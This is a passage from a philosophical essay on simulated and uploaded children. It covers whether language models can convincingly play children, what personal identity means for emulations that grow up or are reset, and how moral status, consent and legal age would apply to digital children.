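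Balog and Bakken then limited what the models could remember. Each model read the text, noted at most four facts, and then answered from those notes without the text. This cut the gap in average scores from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well, so most of the reduction seems to have come from the limit itself. Balog and Bakken don't claim that their program reads or remembers as a child does, since a real ten-year-old also misunderstands things and remembers irrelevant details.

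A wider set of tests gave similar results. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based ten tasks on a standard children's intelligence test and gave them to models playing ages 6 to 16. When the instructions only gave an age, most models still gave the most accurate answers they could, and their scores rose weakly or irregularly with age. Detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, derived from real children's speech and writing, helped the stronger commercial models. Language was fairly easy to adjust, but memory, visual reasoning and speed were not.

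Models can also portray children inaccurately. In the marketing study *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), a simulated seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired. The researchers blame training data that come mostly from internet users aged about 18 to 45.

### Why no year has passed

Suppose these problems disappear, and a model answers exactly like a six-year-old or a seven-year-old, depending on which age the user requests. Even then, nothing has lived through the year in between. The user could ask for the seven-year-old first, or skip to forty and then go back. If someone told the six-year-old a secret, the seven-year-old wouldn't know it, because each conversation starts afresh.

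Milička has since corrected the title of his earlier paper. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), he explains that the model doesn't become less able when it plays a child. Users can set it up to simulate characters of differing ability. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, similarly recommend describing what chatbots do as role play. Playing a six-year-old and then a seven-year-old doesn't make a model a year more developed, just as it wouldn't make an actor a year older.

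Models can also imitate later stages on demand. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write test answers for 23 profiles, ranging from the second stage to the fifth in a scheme much like Kegan's, with six sets of answers per profile and 138 in all. A person would need decades to go through those stages and might never reach the last, but the model could write fourth-stage answers without first passing through the third.

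Adding memories would fix the problem of the secret, but the simulated child's abilities still wouldn't depend on the year in the right way. A real six-year-old who missed a year of school would probably read worse at seven than if she had attended. A simulated one would read worse only if the log mentioned the missed year and the model inferred that it should play a weaker reader. An engineer could also raise Balog and Bakken's memory limit a little each year, but that timetable would come from measurements of other children rather than from anything in the simulated child.

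Matching children's test scores doesn't show that a model thinks like a child of the same age. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solves about as many false-belief problems like the Maxi task as six-year-olds do, but that models often fail when researchers change details, for example by making a container transparent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that similar scores are not evidence of similar underlying processes.

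### The records of a child who died at eight

The parents of a boy who died at eight might want a simulation of him that grows up, built from thousands of photographs, forty hours of video, his drawings and his school exercise books. Whether the simulation could ever be him is a separate question.

The records don't fully determine what the boy was like, even at eight. To have built a mindfile by then at Novoa's pace, he would have had to start at three. His parents made most of the records, and they filmed birthdays and holidays, whereas Novoa advises recording everyday moods and gestures. If the boy was afraid of something and never told anyone, the simulation will have whatever fears the model predicts.

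A perfect record of him at eight would not determine the adult either, because most of what distinguishes one adult from another isn't visible in a child of eight. In 2006 Sarah Hampson and Lewis Goldberg compared teachers' ratings of schoolchildren in Hawaii with the same people's descriptions of themselves about forty years later. The correlations ranged from zero for emotional stability to 0.29 for extraversion, which accounts for about 8% of the differences between people. Personality is probably more stable than these figures suggest, because teachers judge children differently from how adults judge themselves. Intelligence is much more stable. In a Scottish study by Ian Deary and colleagues, test scores at 11 and 77 had a correlation of 0.63, which accounts for about 40% of the differences.

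Everything that would have happened to him after age eight is also missing, including friends, puberty and his first job. The model would have to make these up from other people's lives. If his parents asked for twenty versions of him at 25, those might include a vet, a soldier and a teacher, all consistent with the exercise books.

Forensic artists have a similar problem when they draw a missing child as an adult, and they use photographs of relatives at that age as a guide. Some missing children are found, so the drawings can sometimes be checked. Nobody could check the adult version of a reconstructed boy, so his parents would have to choose what seemed right to them, and they might well choose the man they had hoped he would become.

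The reconstructed son might also be more convincing at 25 than at eight, even though his parents' records contain nothing about him at 25. If language models learn mostly from people between 18 and 45, they should be better at playing a young adult than a child.

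## Whether the copy that grows up is the same person

The parents of the boy who died at eight could still ask whether the simulation was their son or only someone like him, however good it was. Every upload raises that question, but it is harder to answer when the upload grows up, because even an ordinary adult is very unlike the child she used to be.

"The same" can mean qualitatively identical, which is being exactly alike, or numerically identical, which is being one and the same thing. Chalmers illustrates the difference with a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, so being exactly alike is not enough for numerical identity. Childhood suggests that it isn't necessary either. A newborn and a woman of forty differ in almost every measurable way, yet we count them as one person if the newborn grew into the woman.

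Suppose technicians could scan an eight-year-old girl without harming her, and she grows up and turns forty. On the day of the scan, engineers start two uploads of her, both at human speed. One is a growing emulation that also matures to forty. The engineers restore the other to its starting state at the end of every year, so by the woman's fortieth birthday there have been 32 reset children, none older than nine. Theories of personal identity differ on which of these people is the girl.

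### The animal that grows up

The philosopher Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that people are material things, most likely animals. On this biological view, a person lasts as long as the organism does. A person therefore survives ordinary growth, since a woman of forty is the same animal she was as a newborn and as an embryo with no mind. She doesn't need to remember anything, just as an adult fruit fly is the same animal it was as a larva, even though metamorphosis took apart the larva's memory circuits.

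If a person is an organism, the girl is the same person as the woman her body grows into, because scanning her leaves the organism where it is. Neither the grown upload nor any reset child is that person. Most people would probably agree. This view is harder to accept if the scan destroys the girl's body. The grown upload would then love the girl's parents and remember their house, but she would be no more the girl than a stranger is.

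The biological view is an account of how organisms persist, and uploads aren't organisms. So it also leaves open whether the upload at forty is the same person as the upload at nine.

### Chains of memories and traits

The main rival is the psychological view, which Derek Parfit worked out in most detail in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It starts from direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as ordinary people have from one day to the next. Two stages are psychologically continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages links them.

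The chain is important because direct connections fade. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone keeps 90% of her connections to her earlier self each year. After 32 years, the share left is

0.9³² ≈ 0.034

The woman keeps only about 3% of her original psychological connections to the girl, but every link in the chain between them is strong, so she is the same person. The chain probably reaches back to birth, since newborns already carry some learning from one day to the next. It can't reach an early embryo, so on the psychological view nobody was ever one, which strikes many people as odd.

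The grown upload's chain of psychological continuity with the girl is as good as the woman's. But if the girl is both the woman and the grown upload, then the woman is the grown upload, and they are two people. Many defenders of the psychological view therefore add a rule against branching, under which continuity preserves a person only if she has exactly one continuer. Then neither the woman nor the upload is the girl, so the harmless scan ended the girl's life, even though she went home afterwards and noticed nothing. Olson adds that, with this rule, if Martians secretly scanned you and ran the copy, you would abruptly cease to exist.

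He also imagines two societies that each have a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein back, while the British one wants only a replica, to spare him the questioning. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing, so on the psychological view it's hard to distinguish reviving a man from copying him.

One repair requires the connections to run through a continuing brain. According to Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, this "narrow" version is arguably the standard view of personal identity. It supports the intuitive answer that the woman is the same person as the girl and the uploads aren't, because only the woman has the girl's brain. But it leaves open how much a brain can change before it counts as a different one.

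Under closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to the original. In ordinary growth that is the adult, and here it is the woman. If the scan had destroyed the girl, an upload might have been the closest continuer. So whether an upload is the girl can depend on whether somebody else is alive. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable.

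### Surviving more than once

Parfit argued that identity is not what matters. The girl is not numerically identical to several later people, but she is connected to all of them by relation R, his term for psychological connectedness and continuity. He thought this was as good as ordinary survival. The woman is related to the girl in this way through 32 years of growing up, and the uploads are through the scan.

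Connectedness comes in degrees, though. In the illustrative figures, a reset child about to turn nine still has 90% of her connections to the girl, and the woman has 3%. If connectedness matters most, the girl should care more about the reset children than about her own middle age. Parfit thought it could be reasonable to care less about one's distant future, but few people would go that far. Olson objects for a different reason. If kidnappers were going to copy him and then torture either him or the copy, he would much prefer that they tortured the copy, and he doubts that he is unusual. He admits that his reactions could be mistaken.

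In 2015 Michael Cerullo proposed that consciousness can branch. People can survive the loss of either half of the brain. After surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves to treat epilepsy, patients can appear in tests to have two selves, though researchers disagree about whether they do. Cerullo infers from these cases that both halves continue the original consciousness. He holds that a later being continues an earlier one if it has at least half of the earlier one's psychological structure.

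He also imagines machinery that switches someone's brain to artificial neurons and back every 30 milliseconds. If her consciousness continued only in the biological brain, new people would have to appear within a single moment of experience without anyone noticing, which he finds absurd. A defender of the biological view could reply that people cannot tell by introspection whether they have just come into existence with someone else's memories.

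Branching identity works well for the uploads on the day they start, but less well for growing up. If connections are a fair measure of psychological structure, the woman falls far below half, and so does any adult compared with the infant she once was. They count as the same person only through a chain of shorter steps, which Cerullo's definition doesn't include. To avoid hard questions about time, he also offers a version that compares a person and a copy at a single instant. That version doesn't settle whether an infant and the later adult are the same person, or how to treat the reset children that start in later years.

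Cerullo defines personal identity as continuity of consciousness. The woman and the grown upload are then separate selves who both continue the girl, which avoids the claim that one thing is two things. It isn't clear how much this adds to Parfit's view, although Cerullo thinks Parfit leaves consciousness out altogether. Carboncopies, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, also defends branching identity. It rejects the idea that after an upload that leaves the brain unharmed, the original stream of consciousness stays in the brain while an unrelated one begins in the computer.

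### One childhood, thirty-four people

Olson thinks the best defence of uploading treats people as spread out through time, with stages as parts. An infant and an adult are then two stages of one person, while an upload and its source are two people who share their earlier stages. The logic works, but it implies a surprising number of people. The woman, the grown upload and the 32 reset children all shared one childhood, so 34 people were sitting in the girl's chair before the scan, though there would have been only one if the engineers had never switched the uploads on.

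Another view is that a person is a type, as *Moby-Dick* is one book with many copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses this distinction between a type and its copies to allow branching. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that the leading theories of identity assume they are not.

Olson objects to treating people as patterns because patterns can't change. If someone moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs form a different pattern, but the square doesn't become round. On the pattern view, then, ordinary growth threatens the girl's survival more than uploading does. Each reset child begins with exactly the pattern she had at eight, which the woman lost decades ago. A supporter of the view could define a type broad enough to include the newborn, the girl and the woman, but then the woman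 and the grown upload would be one person, even if they had never met.

| View | Girl and woman | Girl and grown upload | Girl and a reset child | Woman and grown upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Psychological, no branching | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Psychological, same brain | Same | Different | Different | Different |
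| Closest continuer | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Parfit | Relation R holds | Relation R holds | Relation R holds | Different |
| Branching identity, with chains | Continues her | Continues her | Continues her | Different |
| Stages | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Broad type | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Two successive reset children are also different people on most of these views, because each comes from the girl and neither comes from the other. Only the broad type makes them one person. The biological view gives no clear answer about them, for the same reason it gives none about the growth of an upload.

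### Does surviving childhood mean surviving uploading?

A good scan would alter the girl's mind much less than the next ten years will, so one could argue that anyone who thinks she survives growing up should also think she survives uploading.

The best reply is that how the brain changes matters, not how much. Childhood rewires the brain without replacing it, and most of the neurons in the woman's cortex were already there when she was born. Each state of her brain also produces the next. A scan may preserve her wiring perfectly, but uploading replaces her brain with a different machine all at once. In Olson's view, a material thing can survive having all its parts replaced gradually, but not all at once.

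The comparison with childhood defeats one objection, that the grown upload can't be the girl because the upload is so unlike an eight-year-old. The comparison works better for gradual replacement, which is slow, as growing up is.

Chalmers gives an argument for each side. The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that leaves the original person unharmed. The upload is not the original, who is still alive, and destroying the original's brain would not turn the upload into her, so nobody survives destructive scanning. The optimistic argument starts with surgeons who replace someone's brain 1% at a time. If she survives each step, she survives all 100. Surgeons could then do the same thing in hours, in seconds and finally in an instant, and it's hard to see how fast the replacement would have to be to kill her.

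The two arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best answer to the pessimistic argument is that a harmless scan splits a person in two, in Parfit's sense. The pessimist's best answer to the optimistic argument is that gradual replacement preserves the person through a series of partly replaced brains, which an instant upload lacks. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan and considers gradual replacement the safest method. Philosophers as a group are more pessimistic. In a 2020 survey question about uploading, roughly twice as many answered "death" as "survival".

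Weber argues that a person would survive gradual replacement but not scanning, a view that Chalmers also seems drawn to. He is answering Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who think the speed of replacement can't matter. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and they see no point at which shortening that time, even to an instant, would stop the person from surviving.

Weber replies that speed matters because a thing persists when its own earlier states produce its later ones, and a new part contributes to this only after it has worked alongside the old parts for a while. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97% of the parts are old at any moment. If ten are replaced, 70% are old, and if all of them are replaced at once, none are.

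For a girl whose replacement takes ten years, the pace is 273 neurons a second. If a new part needed a month to settle in, the share of her brain still settling in at any moment would be

273 × 86,400 × 30 / 86 billion ≈ 0.8%

On the narrow psychological view, she would very likely survive that, but she would not survive having her whole brain replaced in an afternoon. Between these cases there must be either a sharp limit or a range in which it is indeterminate whether she survives. Weber accepts this and points out that the same problem arises for ships and trees. It is harder, though, to believe that one's own survival could be indeterminate.

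The ordinary biological view also allows her to survive the gradual replacement of her brain, as long as the rest of the organism stays alive. But if her body died later while her artificial brain kept working, on this view she would be dead even though her thoughts continued.

The safest method for preserving a child's identity may not be the best one for her development. If her neurons are gradually replaced with devices that can't change, she may survive but never finish growing up. If a scan destroys her brain and an emulation that can grow takes over, the person who grows up may not be her.

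### Whose seventh birthday?

The grown upload remembers the girl's seventh birthday, although the computer she runs on did not exist then. An upload of a forty-year-old would remember a whole childhood in this way. Someone might object that these memories are not the upload's own, so the upload can't be the person who had that childhood. Olson calls such memories false when the copy is not the original.

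The objection is circular, because whether the memory is hers depends on whether she is the girl. The concept of quasi-memory, which Sydney Shoemaker introduced and Parfit adopted, avoids this problem. Someone quasi-remembers a birthday if she seems to remember it, somebody really had it, and the birthday caused the apparent memory in the right way. The definition leaves open whose birthday it was.

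The grown upload quasi-remembers the party if a scan counts as the right kind of cause. The boy reconstructed from home videos does not quasi-remember anything that the language model made up. Ordinary adults also quasi-remember only part of their childhoods. Most remember almost nothing from before the age of three, and some of what they think they remember comes from photographs and family stories.

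People who think personal identity requires a continuing brain will say that a scan is the wrong kind of cause to preserve it. Their position is consistent, but it rests on their theory of identity, and the birthday adds no support. Even on their view, only the first eight years are in dispute, and the grown upload is a thirty-two-year-old who also has memories of someone else's childhood.

### A person or a record?

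A fixed emulation, which never learns, may seem more like a very detailed record of the girl than like a person.

Unlike a recording, a fixed emulation, which cannot learn, still has to work out its answers. If emulations can be conscious at all, it may be conscious while it does so. Warby (2021), in *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading*, suggests that a person is what a body does rather than the body itself. On that view, the saved scan is a record, and a running copy can be a person whether or not she learns. Brain surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form lasting memories of events. He was clearly still a person for the remaining 55 years of his life, although unlike a fixed emulation he could learn some skills.

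A more serious problem is whether a fixed emulation stays the same person from one day to the next. If her activity dies away overnight, she returns to exactly the state she started in, just as she would if the saved file were reloaded. Someone who thinks each reset ends one child and begins another would have to say the same about every such night, or explain why it matters that the same hardware stayed on.

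Hanson expects ems to be relaxed about resets and to see a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. This is plausible for an accountant who loses an afternoon and has another copy at the next desk with nearly all the same memories. But a reset child loses a whole year, including every friend she made in it, and nobody else remembers living it.

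### Copies that drift apart

Hanson leaves open whether identity among ems "degrades continuously or discretely" as copies become more different. If the woman and the grown upload each lose a tenth of their connections to the girl every year, independently, the share they still have in common after n years is

0.9²ⁿ

That is 81% after one year, less than half after four and about 0.1% when they are forty. If identity fades continuously, it might follow a curve like this one. If it ends at a particular point, there has to be a threshold. A threshold of one half would make them different people at eleven, though neither would notice anything that day.

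Copies of children should drift apart faster than copies of adults, because children change faster. If an adult keeps 98% of her connections each year, and two copies of her lose connections independently, they would still have about half of her original connections in common after 17 years. Hanson expects the copies of one human to form a clan whose members trust each other more than identical twins do. Such trust seems more likely among copies of a fifty-year-old than among copies of a child who grow up in different homes.

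The critic Steven Poole doubts that Hanson's society would get started. In a Guardian review that Hanson quotes, Poole writes that if someone said they would upload him and then destroy his body, "I will take this as a threat of murder." The first ems would have human minds, so Poole expects them to feel the same way, and much of Hanson's forecast would then fail.

Hanson gives Poole the same answer he gives McCluskey, that cultures adapt to new eras. This is a reasonable prediction. The people most afraid of scanning would also refuse it, so the first ems would descend from people who were less worried. But Poole claims that scanning kills the person whose body it destroys. If he is right, it would still kill people in a culture that had stopped worrying about it, so Hanson's reply doesn't address his claim.

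Worley predicts that ems will have a much weaker sense of individual identity than even Hanson expects, and that their societies may come to resemble ant nests or beehives. He thinks people at the latest stages of thought see the boundaries of the self as fluid, and that ems could do without many of the physical features that mark people as individuals. He is less sure of this forecast than of his others, and it relies on the same doubtful stages. It also concerns only how ems will see themselves. The woman might come to think of the grown upload as another part of herself, but this wouldn't make them one person, any more than close twins become one person by feeling that they are.

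## What development means for moral status

Even if nobody can settle whether the grown upload is the girl, her makers have to decide how to treat her. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. A mouse probably has moral status, and a rock doesn't. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) discusses two properties that philosophers often link to moral status, sentience and sapience. Sentience is the capacity to feel things, such as pain. Sapience is a set of higher abilities, including self-awareness and responding to reasons. On a common view, many animals have some moral status because they are sentient, and people have a higher status because they are sapient.

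If emulations can be conscious, an uploaded eight-year-old has both sentience and sapience. A newborn can feel pain but has hardly any sapience, and an early embryo has neither. Theories that tie moral status to development therefore matter less for the uploaded child than for an infant or embryo grown in software.

### Does a mind need a past?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one grew in a womb and engineers designed the other. They call this the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination (ontogeny is the development of an individual). Their best evidence is that people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby. On this principle, a man whom engineers created as a 25-year-old, with memories of an invented childhood,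 would have the same moral status as a man who had grown up, provided their functionality and conscious experience were the same.

Some philosophers think a mind needs a past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by chance, rearranging the molecules of a dead tree into an exact replica of him. This Swampman seems to recognise Davidson's friends, but it has never met them, and it never learned the word "house" from any house. Davidson concluded that its words meant nothing and that it had no thoughts. Fred Dretske, who believed that what a brain state represents depends on evolution and learning, accepted that such a creature would have no experiences either.

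This would mean that history affects moral status indirectly, by determining which beings have experiences. It wouldn't refute Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, which covers only beings with the same conscious experience. But it is hard to believe that a being's history determines whether it feels pain. A doctor who found Swampman screaming with a broken leg would not need to know where it came from before giving it morphine.

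The girl's upload is in a stronger position than Swampman anyway, because the scan connects her to eight years of learning about real houses and friends. A newborn brain generated from statistics has no such connection, but the child would start acquiring a history on her first day, and by eight she would have as much of one as other children. The invented man is the hardest case because his memories are of events that never happened, though he could presumably still suffer.

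A being's origin can also create duties without changing its status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that parents have duties to their own child that they don't have to an identical child next door, and think the makers of an artificial mind may have similar duties to it. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza hold that only psychological and social properties bear directly on status. They also think someone who controls a simulated being's whole world would have "the obligations of a god" towards it.

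### Potential

Suppose the engineers start three more copies of the girl, all of which can learn. Ada has working rules for growth, but the engineers switch them off, so she stays eight forever. Beth is growing normally when the engineers delete her after a month. Cleo can never mature because nobody knew how to write the growth rules she would need.

The argument from potential comes from debates about abortion and embryo research. In its simplest form, the argument is that a being that will normally become a person already has a person's right to life. The usual objection is that potential holders of a right don't yet have it, just as the heir to a throne can't yet give orders as king. Harvard Magazine's *Debating the Moral Status of the Embryo* reports a related exchange between Michael Sandel and Robert George. Sandel says that every oak was once an acorn, but this doesn't make an acorn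 an oak, and nobody mourns an acorn eaten by a squirrel the way they would mourn a fallen oak. George answers that saplings aren't mature oaks either, yet nobody doubts that infants have the same dignity as adults.

George's reply works against anyone who ties full moral status to maturity, but it doesn't show that infants get their status from their potential, since infants can feel and acorns can't. *Acorns and Embryos*, in The New Atlantis, argues instead from continuity. It holds that an embryo is a human being at an early stage, as a teenager is at a later one, so it has the status that human being has at every other stage. Whether this argument applies to software depends on whether a simulated embryo is a human being at all, and the argument's supporters have no obvious reason to think it is.

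Basing moral status on potential gives strange results for the three copies. Ada still has potential, because her makers could turn her growth back on. Cleo doesn't, so she would have a lower status than Ada, even though the two might think and feel exactly alike. If another laboratory then published working rules of growth, Cleo's makers could install them, so her status would apparently rise on publication, before anything in her had changed.

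Michael Tooley made much the same objection in 1972 with an imaginary injection that would cause a kitten to grow into a creature with a human mind. The injection would give every kitten the potential to become a person, but it still wouldn't be wrong to leave them as cats. Defenders of potential reply that an embryo directs its own growth, while the kitten needs somebody to change what it is. By that standard, Cleo is like the kittens. The saved file of the girl's brain is harder to classify, since it contains everything needed to grow up except a computer to run on. If its potential gives it a right to life, copying the file a million times would create a million beings with that right, and deleting the copies would wrongfully kill them all.

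None of this lowers the moral status of Ada, Beth or Cleo, because an eight-year-old already has the abilities that matter for it. Cleo's future may be worse than Ada's could have been, but Cleo has the same claim not to be hurt today.

### How much each copy has to lose

Beth's makers might say that deleting her did little harm, because the girl's saved file still exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes roughly this position in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He thinks deleting the last copy of an emulated brain would be terrible, but deleting one of several would be "at worst like property damage", since someone could restore it from a backup. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who works on brain emulation, told Live Science for *Uploading the Mind* that emulations could have "partial deaths", losing only the memories made since the last backup.

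For Beth, that means a month. But a backup does her no good if nobody runs it, and Aaronson's test depends only on whether a copy exists. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for later revival, notes that some supporters of emulation reject the idea altogether, holding that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is a death.

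Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) offers a way to measure what someone loses by dying. He thinks the strength of a being's present interest in its future depends on how good the future would be and on how closely its mind now is connected to its mind then. He calls this a time-relative interest. In symbols, if v(t) is the value of the year t years from now and c(t) is the strength of the connection to it, the total is

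Σ c(t) · v(t)

Suppose Beth would have had 70 more years, each worth 1. On the last section's made-up figures, she would keep 90% of her connections each year until eighteen and 98% each year after that. Weighted by the connections that remain, her 70 years add up to about 18. If a newborn kept only half of her connections each year until she was eight, and then changed as Beth does, the total would be about 1. On McMahan's account, deleting an emulated newborn would be much less bad for the newborn than deleting Beth would be for Beth.

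Many people reject this conclusion because it applies equally to biological newborns. McMahan was troubled that it might permit killing an orphaned infant so that its organs could save other children. He applies the account mainly to beings below a threshold of mental capacity. He thinks killing a being above that threshold is wrong because it fails to respect a person, regardless of how many years of life the victim loses. An eight-year-old is probably above the threshold.

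Cleo's total is higher than Beth's. Because she never matures, she might change as slowly as an adult and keep 98% of her connections each year, which would give her about 37. She would then have the stronger interest in staying alive if her years were worth at least half as much as Beth's. So McMahan's account doesn't support the idea that a child who will never grow up has less to lose by dying. But it's a little odd that stopping a child's development could double her stake in her own future, which suggests that psychological connection can't be all that matters.

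### An open future, and the goods of childhood

Joel Feinberg's essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) fits Ada's case better. Feinberg described rights that children can't yet use but that adults must save for them, such as the right to choose a career, a religion or whether to have children. Parents can violate these rights years in advance. Sterilising a baby, for example, takes away a choice she would have made at thirty. One of his main examples was the US Supreme Court case in which Amish parents won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

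By keeping Ada at eight, her makers close off every adult option. She seems to hold Feinberg's rights now, and her makers have ensured she can never use them. They could object that these rights belong to the adult a child will become, and that Ada won't become one, so no one is wronged. But the same reasoning would excuse killing a child, which also prevents the adult from ever existing.

Cleo had no future as an adult, so her makers could not close off options in it. They could still owe her the choices she could handle, such as whom to live with and what to learn, and she could handle more of them as she gained experience. Claudia Mills has pointed out that no upbringing keeps every option open, since a child who spends her afternoons on the violin can't spend them on gymnastics. Engineers could run a copy of the child for each activity, but each copy would still live only one of the two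 lives.

In Feinberg's argument, childhood is mostly preparation for adulthood, but other philosophers, including Anca Gheaus, think childhood has goods of its own, such as unstructured play, a vivid imagination and freedom from responsibility. Patrick Tomlin has asked whether children are more like saplings, which are small, unfinished trees, or like caterpillars, which live a different kind of life from butterflies. If children are like caterpillars, Ada's life might be good for as long as it lasts. Sarah Hannan argues that childhood is on the whole bad for children, partly because they depend so much on other people.

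The goods of childhood might not last fifty years. Ada still learns, so by then she has fifty-eight years of memories and has watched her playmates grow up and leave. She may have lost much of the innocence that made being eight enjoyable while keeping an eight-year-old's poor impulse control. Her makers could avoid this by resetting her every year, but then no copy of her would live past nine.

### Stopping a child from growing

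So Ada has the same status as any other eight-year-old, which is why it is wrong to stop her growing. Her makers couldn't defend themselves by saying that she is only a child, because they kept her from growing up.

Doctors have deliberately stopped a child's growth at least once. In 2004 a Seattle hospital treated a six-year-old called Ashley, whose brain condition had left her with roughly the mental abilities of a baby. At her parents' request, doctors gave her high doses of oestrogen to keep her small and removed her womb and breast buds. The parents said a smaller daughter would be more comfortable and easier for them to lift and take on outings. Disability groups objected that she had the same dignity as other children and that nobody would do this to a child without her disability. The hospital later admitted it should have obtained a court order before removing her womb.

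The treatment changed Ashley's body, but her mind wasn't expected to mature with or without it. Ada's makers stop a mind that would have matured, so they need a much better reason than Ashley's parents did. A temporary pause is easier to justify. Doctors have used drugs for decades to pause puberty in children who start it at five or six, then let it resume a few years later.

Another problem with keeping Ada at eight is that her dependence never ends. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares emulations to very small children, because whoever controls the hardware can change or erase them. He adapts a definition by Nicholas Vrousalis, under which someone is extremely vulnerable to you if she needs something to flourish that she can get only from you, and you are free to withhold it. Chomanski grants that philosophers disagree about whether such vulnerability is good for children,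 but he thinks an indefinite period of it would be bad for adults.

But Chomanski doesn't conclude that nobody should make emulations. He imagines a genie who offers a man a deal: the genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child, with a hidden device that lets the man control the child's moods and kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. The answer depends on how likely people are to exploit the child's vulnerability, so he looks for institutions that would prevent it, and he prefers competing ones to a single central authority. Competition should help an adult upload who can compare hosts and leave a bad one. It would help Ada much less, since an eight-year-old usually stays where adults put her.

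Cleo's makers took nothing away from her, and they could say that they only knew how to make a copy that doesn't grow. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom says it is generally unethical to create a person whose life is likely to be not worth living. Cleo's life might well pass that test. But her makers could have left the file unopened until somebody could write the rules for growth. Cleo wouldn't have noticed the wait, even if it had lasted a century. Because they started her early, they owe her at least a serious attempt to write those rules, and the choice of whether to install them.

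### Who can consent to the scan?

Parents can agree to dangerous treatment for a child if it is in her interest, but they generally can't put her in danger to benefit other people. By that standard, they plainly can't agree to a scan that destroys a healthy girl's brain so that an employer can have flexible workers.

A dying child is different, and an English court has already dealt with a similar case. In 2016 a fourteen-year-old girl with terminal cancer wanted her body frozen in the hope of future revival, but her divorced parents disagreed. The judge, Peter Jackson, left the decision to her mother and stressed that he was settling a family dispute, not endorsing the science. The girl understood what she was asking for and had written to the court herself. An eight-year-old would understand much less, and preserving her brain well might require starting the procedure while she was still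 alive.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper about whom to upload first, recommends someone "of an appropriate age". It also asks whether an emulation would be legally bound by a contract that the original person signed. One could argue that an adult's upload remembers signing and still wants what the adult wanted. The girl's upload remembers only that her parents signed. She also wakes up dependent on her makers without having agreed to it, although biological children don't agree to be born either.

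The makers of a digital child could ask for her approval once she had grown up. Her approval would be poor evidence if they had raised twenty copies and asked only the most agreeable one. In a passage quoted in *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman similarly warn that informed consent isn't enough to protect digital minds when somebody can engineer it, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into a huge exploited class.

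### Eighteen by which clock?

If the eight-year-old girl runs at 1,000 times human speed, she will have the mind of an eighteen-year-old in about four days, but her birth certificate will still put her age at eight. If legal adulthood depended on calendar age, she would have to wait ten more years to become an adult, or 10,000 years of her own time. A copy of her running at a hundredth of human speed would become an adult after about five weeks of her own time.

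Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters morally, people should count subjective time. Their example is an upload serving a four-year prison sentence. At 1,000 times human speed, four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in about a day and a half. Subjective time is also the better measure for an emulated child, because it measures how long she has had to grow up.

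Counting subjective years isn't enough, though. After ten subjective years Cleo is eighteen by that count, but she doesn't have an eighteen-year-old's brain. Biological people with intellectual disabilities still become legal adults at eighteen, and a court may appoint someone to make some of their decisions. Cleo could have the same arrangement, preferably a limited one, because she would have ten more years of experience than an ordinary eight-year-old. An employer also couldn't add up the years lived by the 32 reset children and treat them together as an adult.

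Subjective time would also be easy to abuse. At a thousand times human speed, a company could start an eight-year-old on Monday and have her sign a contract as an adult on Friday, before anyone outside had checked how she was raised. A social worker who visited every week would see her once every 19 years of her life, and 82 years would pass for her before a custody hearing a month away. Gizmodo's *Would It Be Evil to Build a Functional Brain* covers Sandberg's suggestion that emulations might have a right to live in real time. This sounds like a matter of preference for adults, but a rule that children run at human speed until they grow up would let courts and inspectors protect them. On Hanson's assumptions, raising them this way would cost about the same.

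### The law as it stands

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as "every human being below the age of eighteen years", unless the law that applies to the child sets an earlier age of majority. It doesn't define "human being". Governments wrote it in the 1980s without uploads in mind, and a court would probably decide that a program isn't one. If the Convention did cover Ada, her makers would be in legal trouble, because Article 6 requires governments to ensure a child's survival and development as far as possible. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified it.

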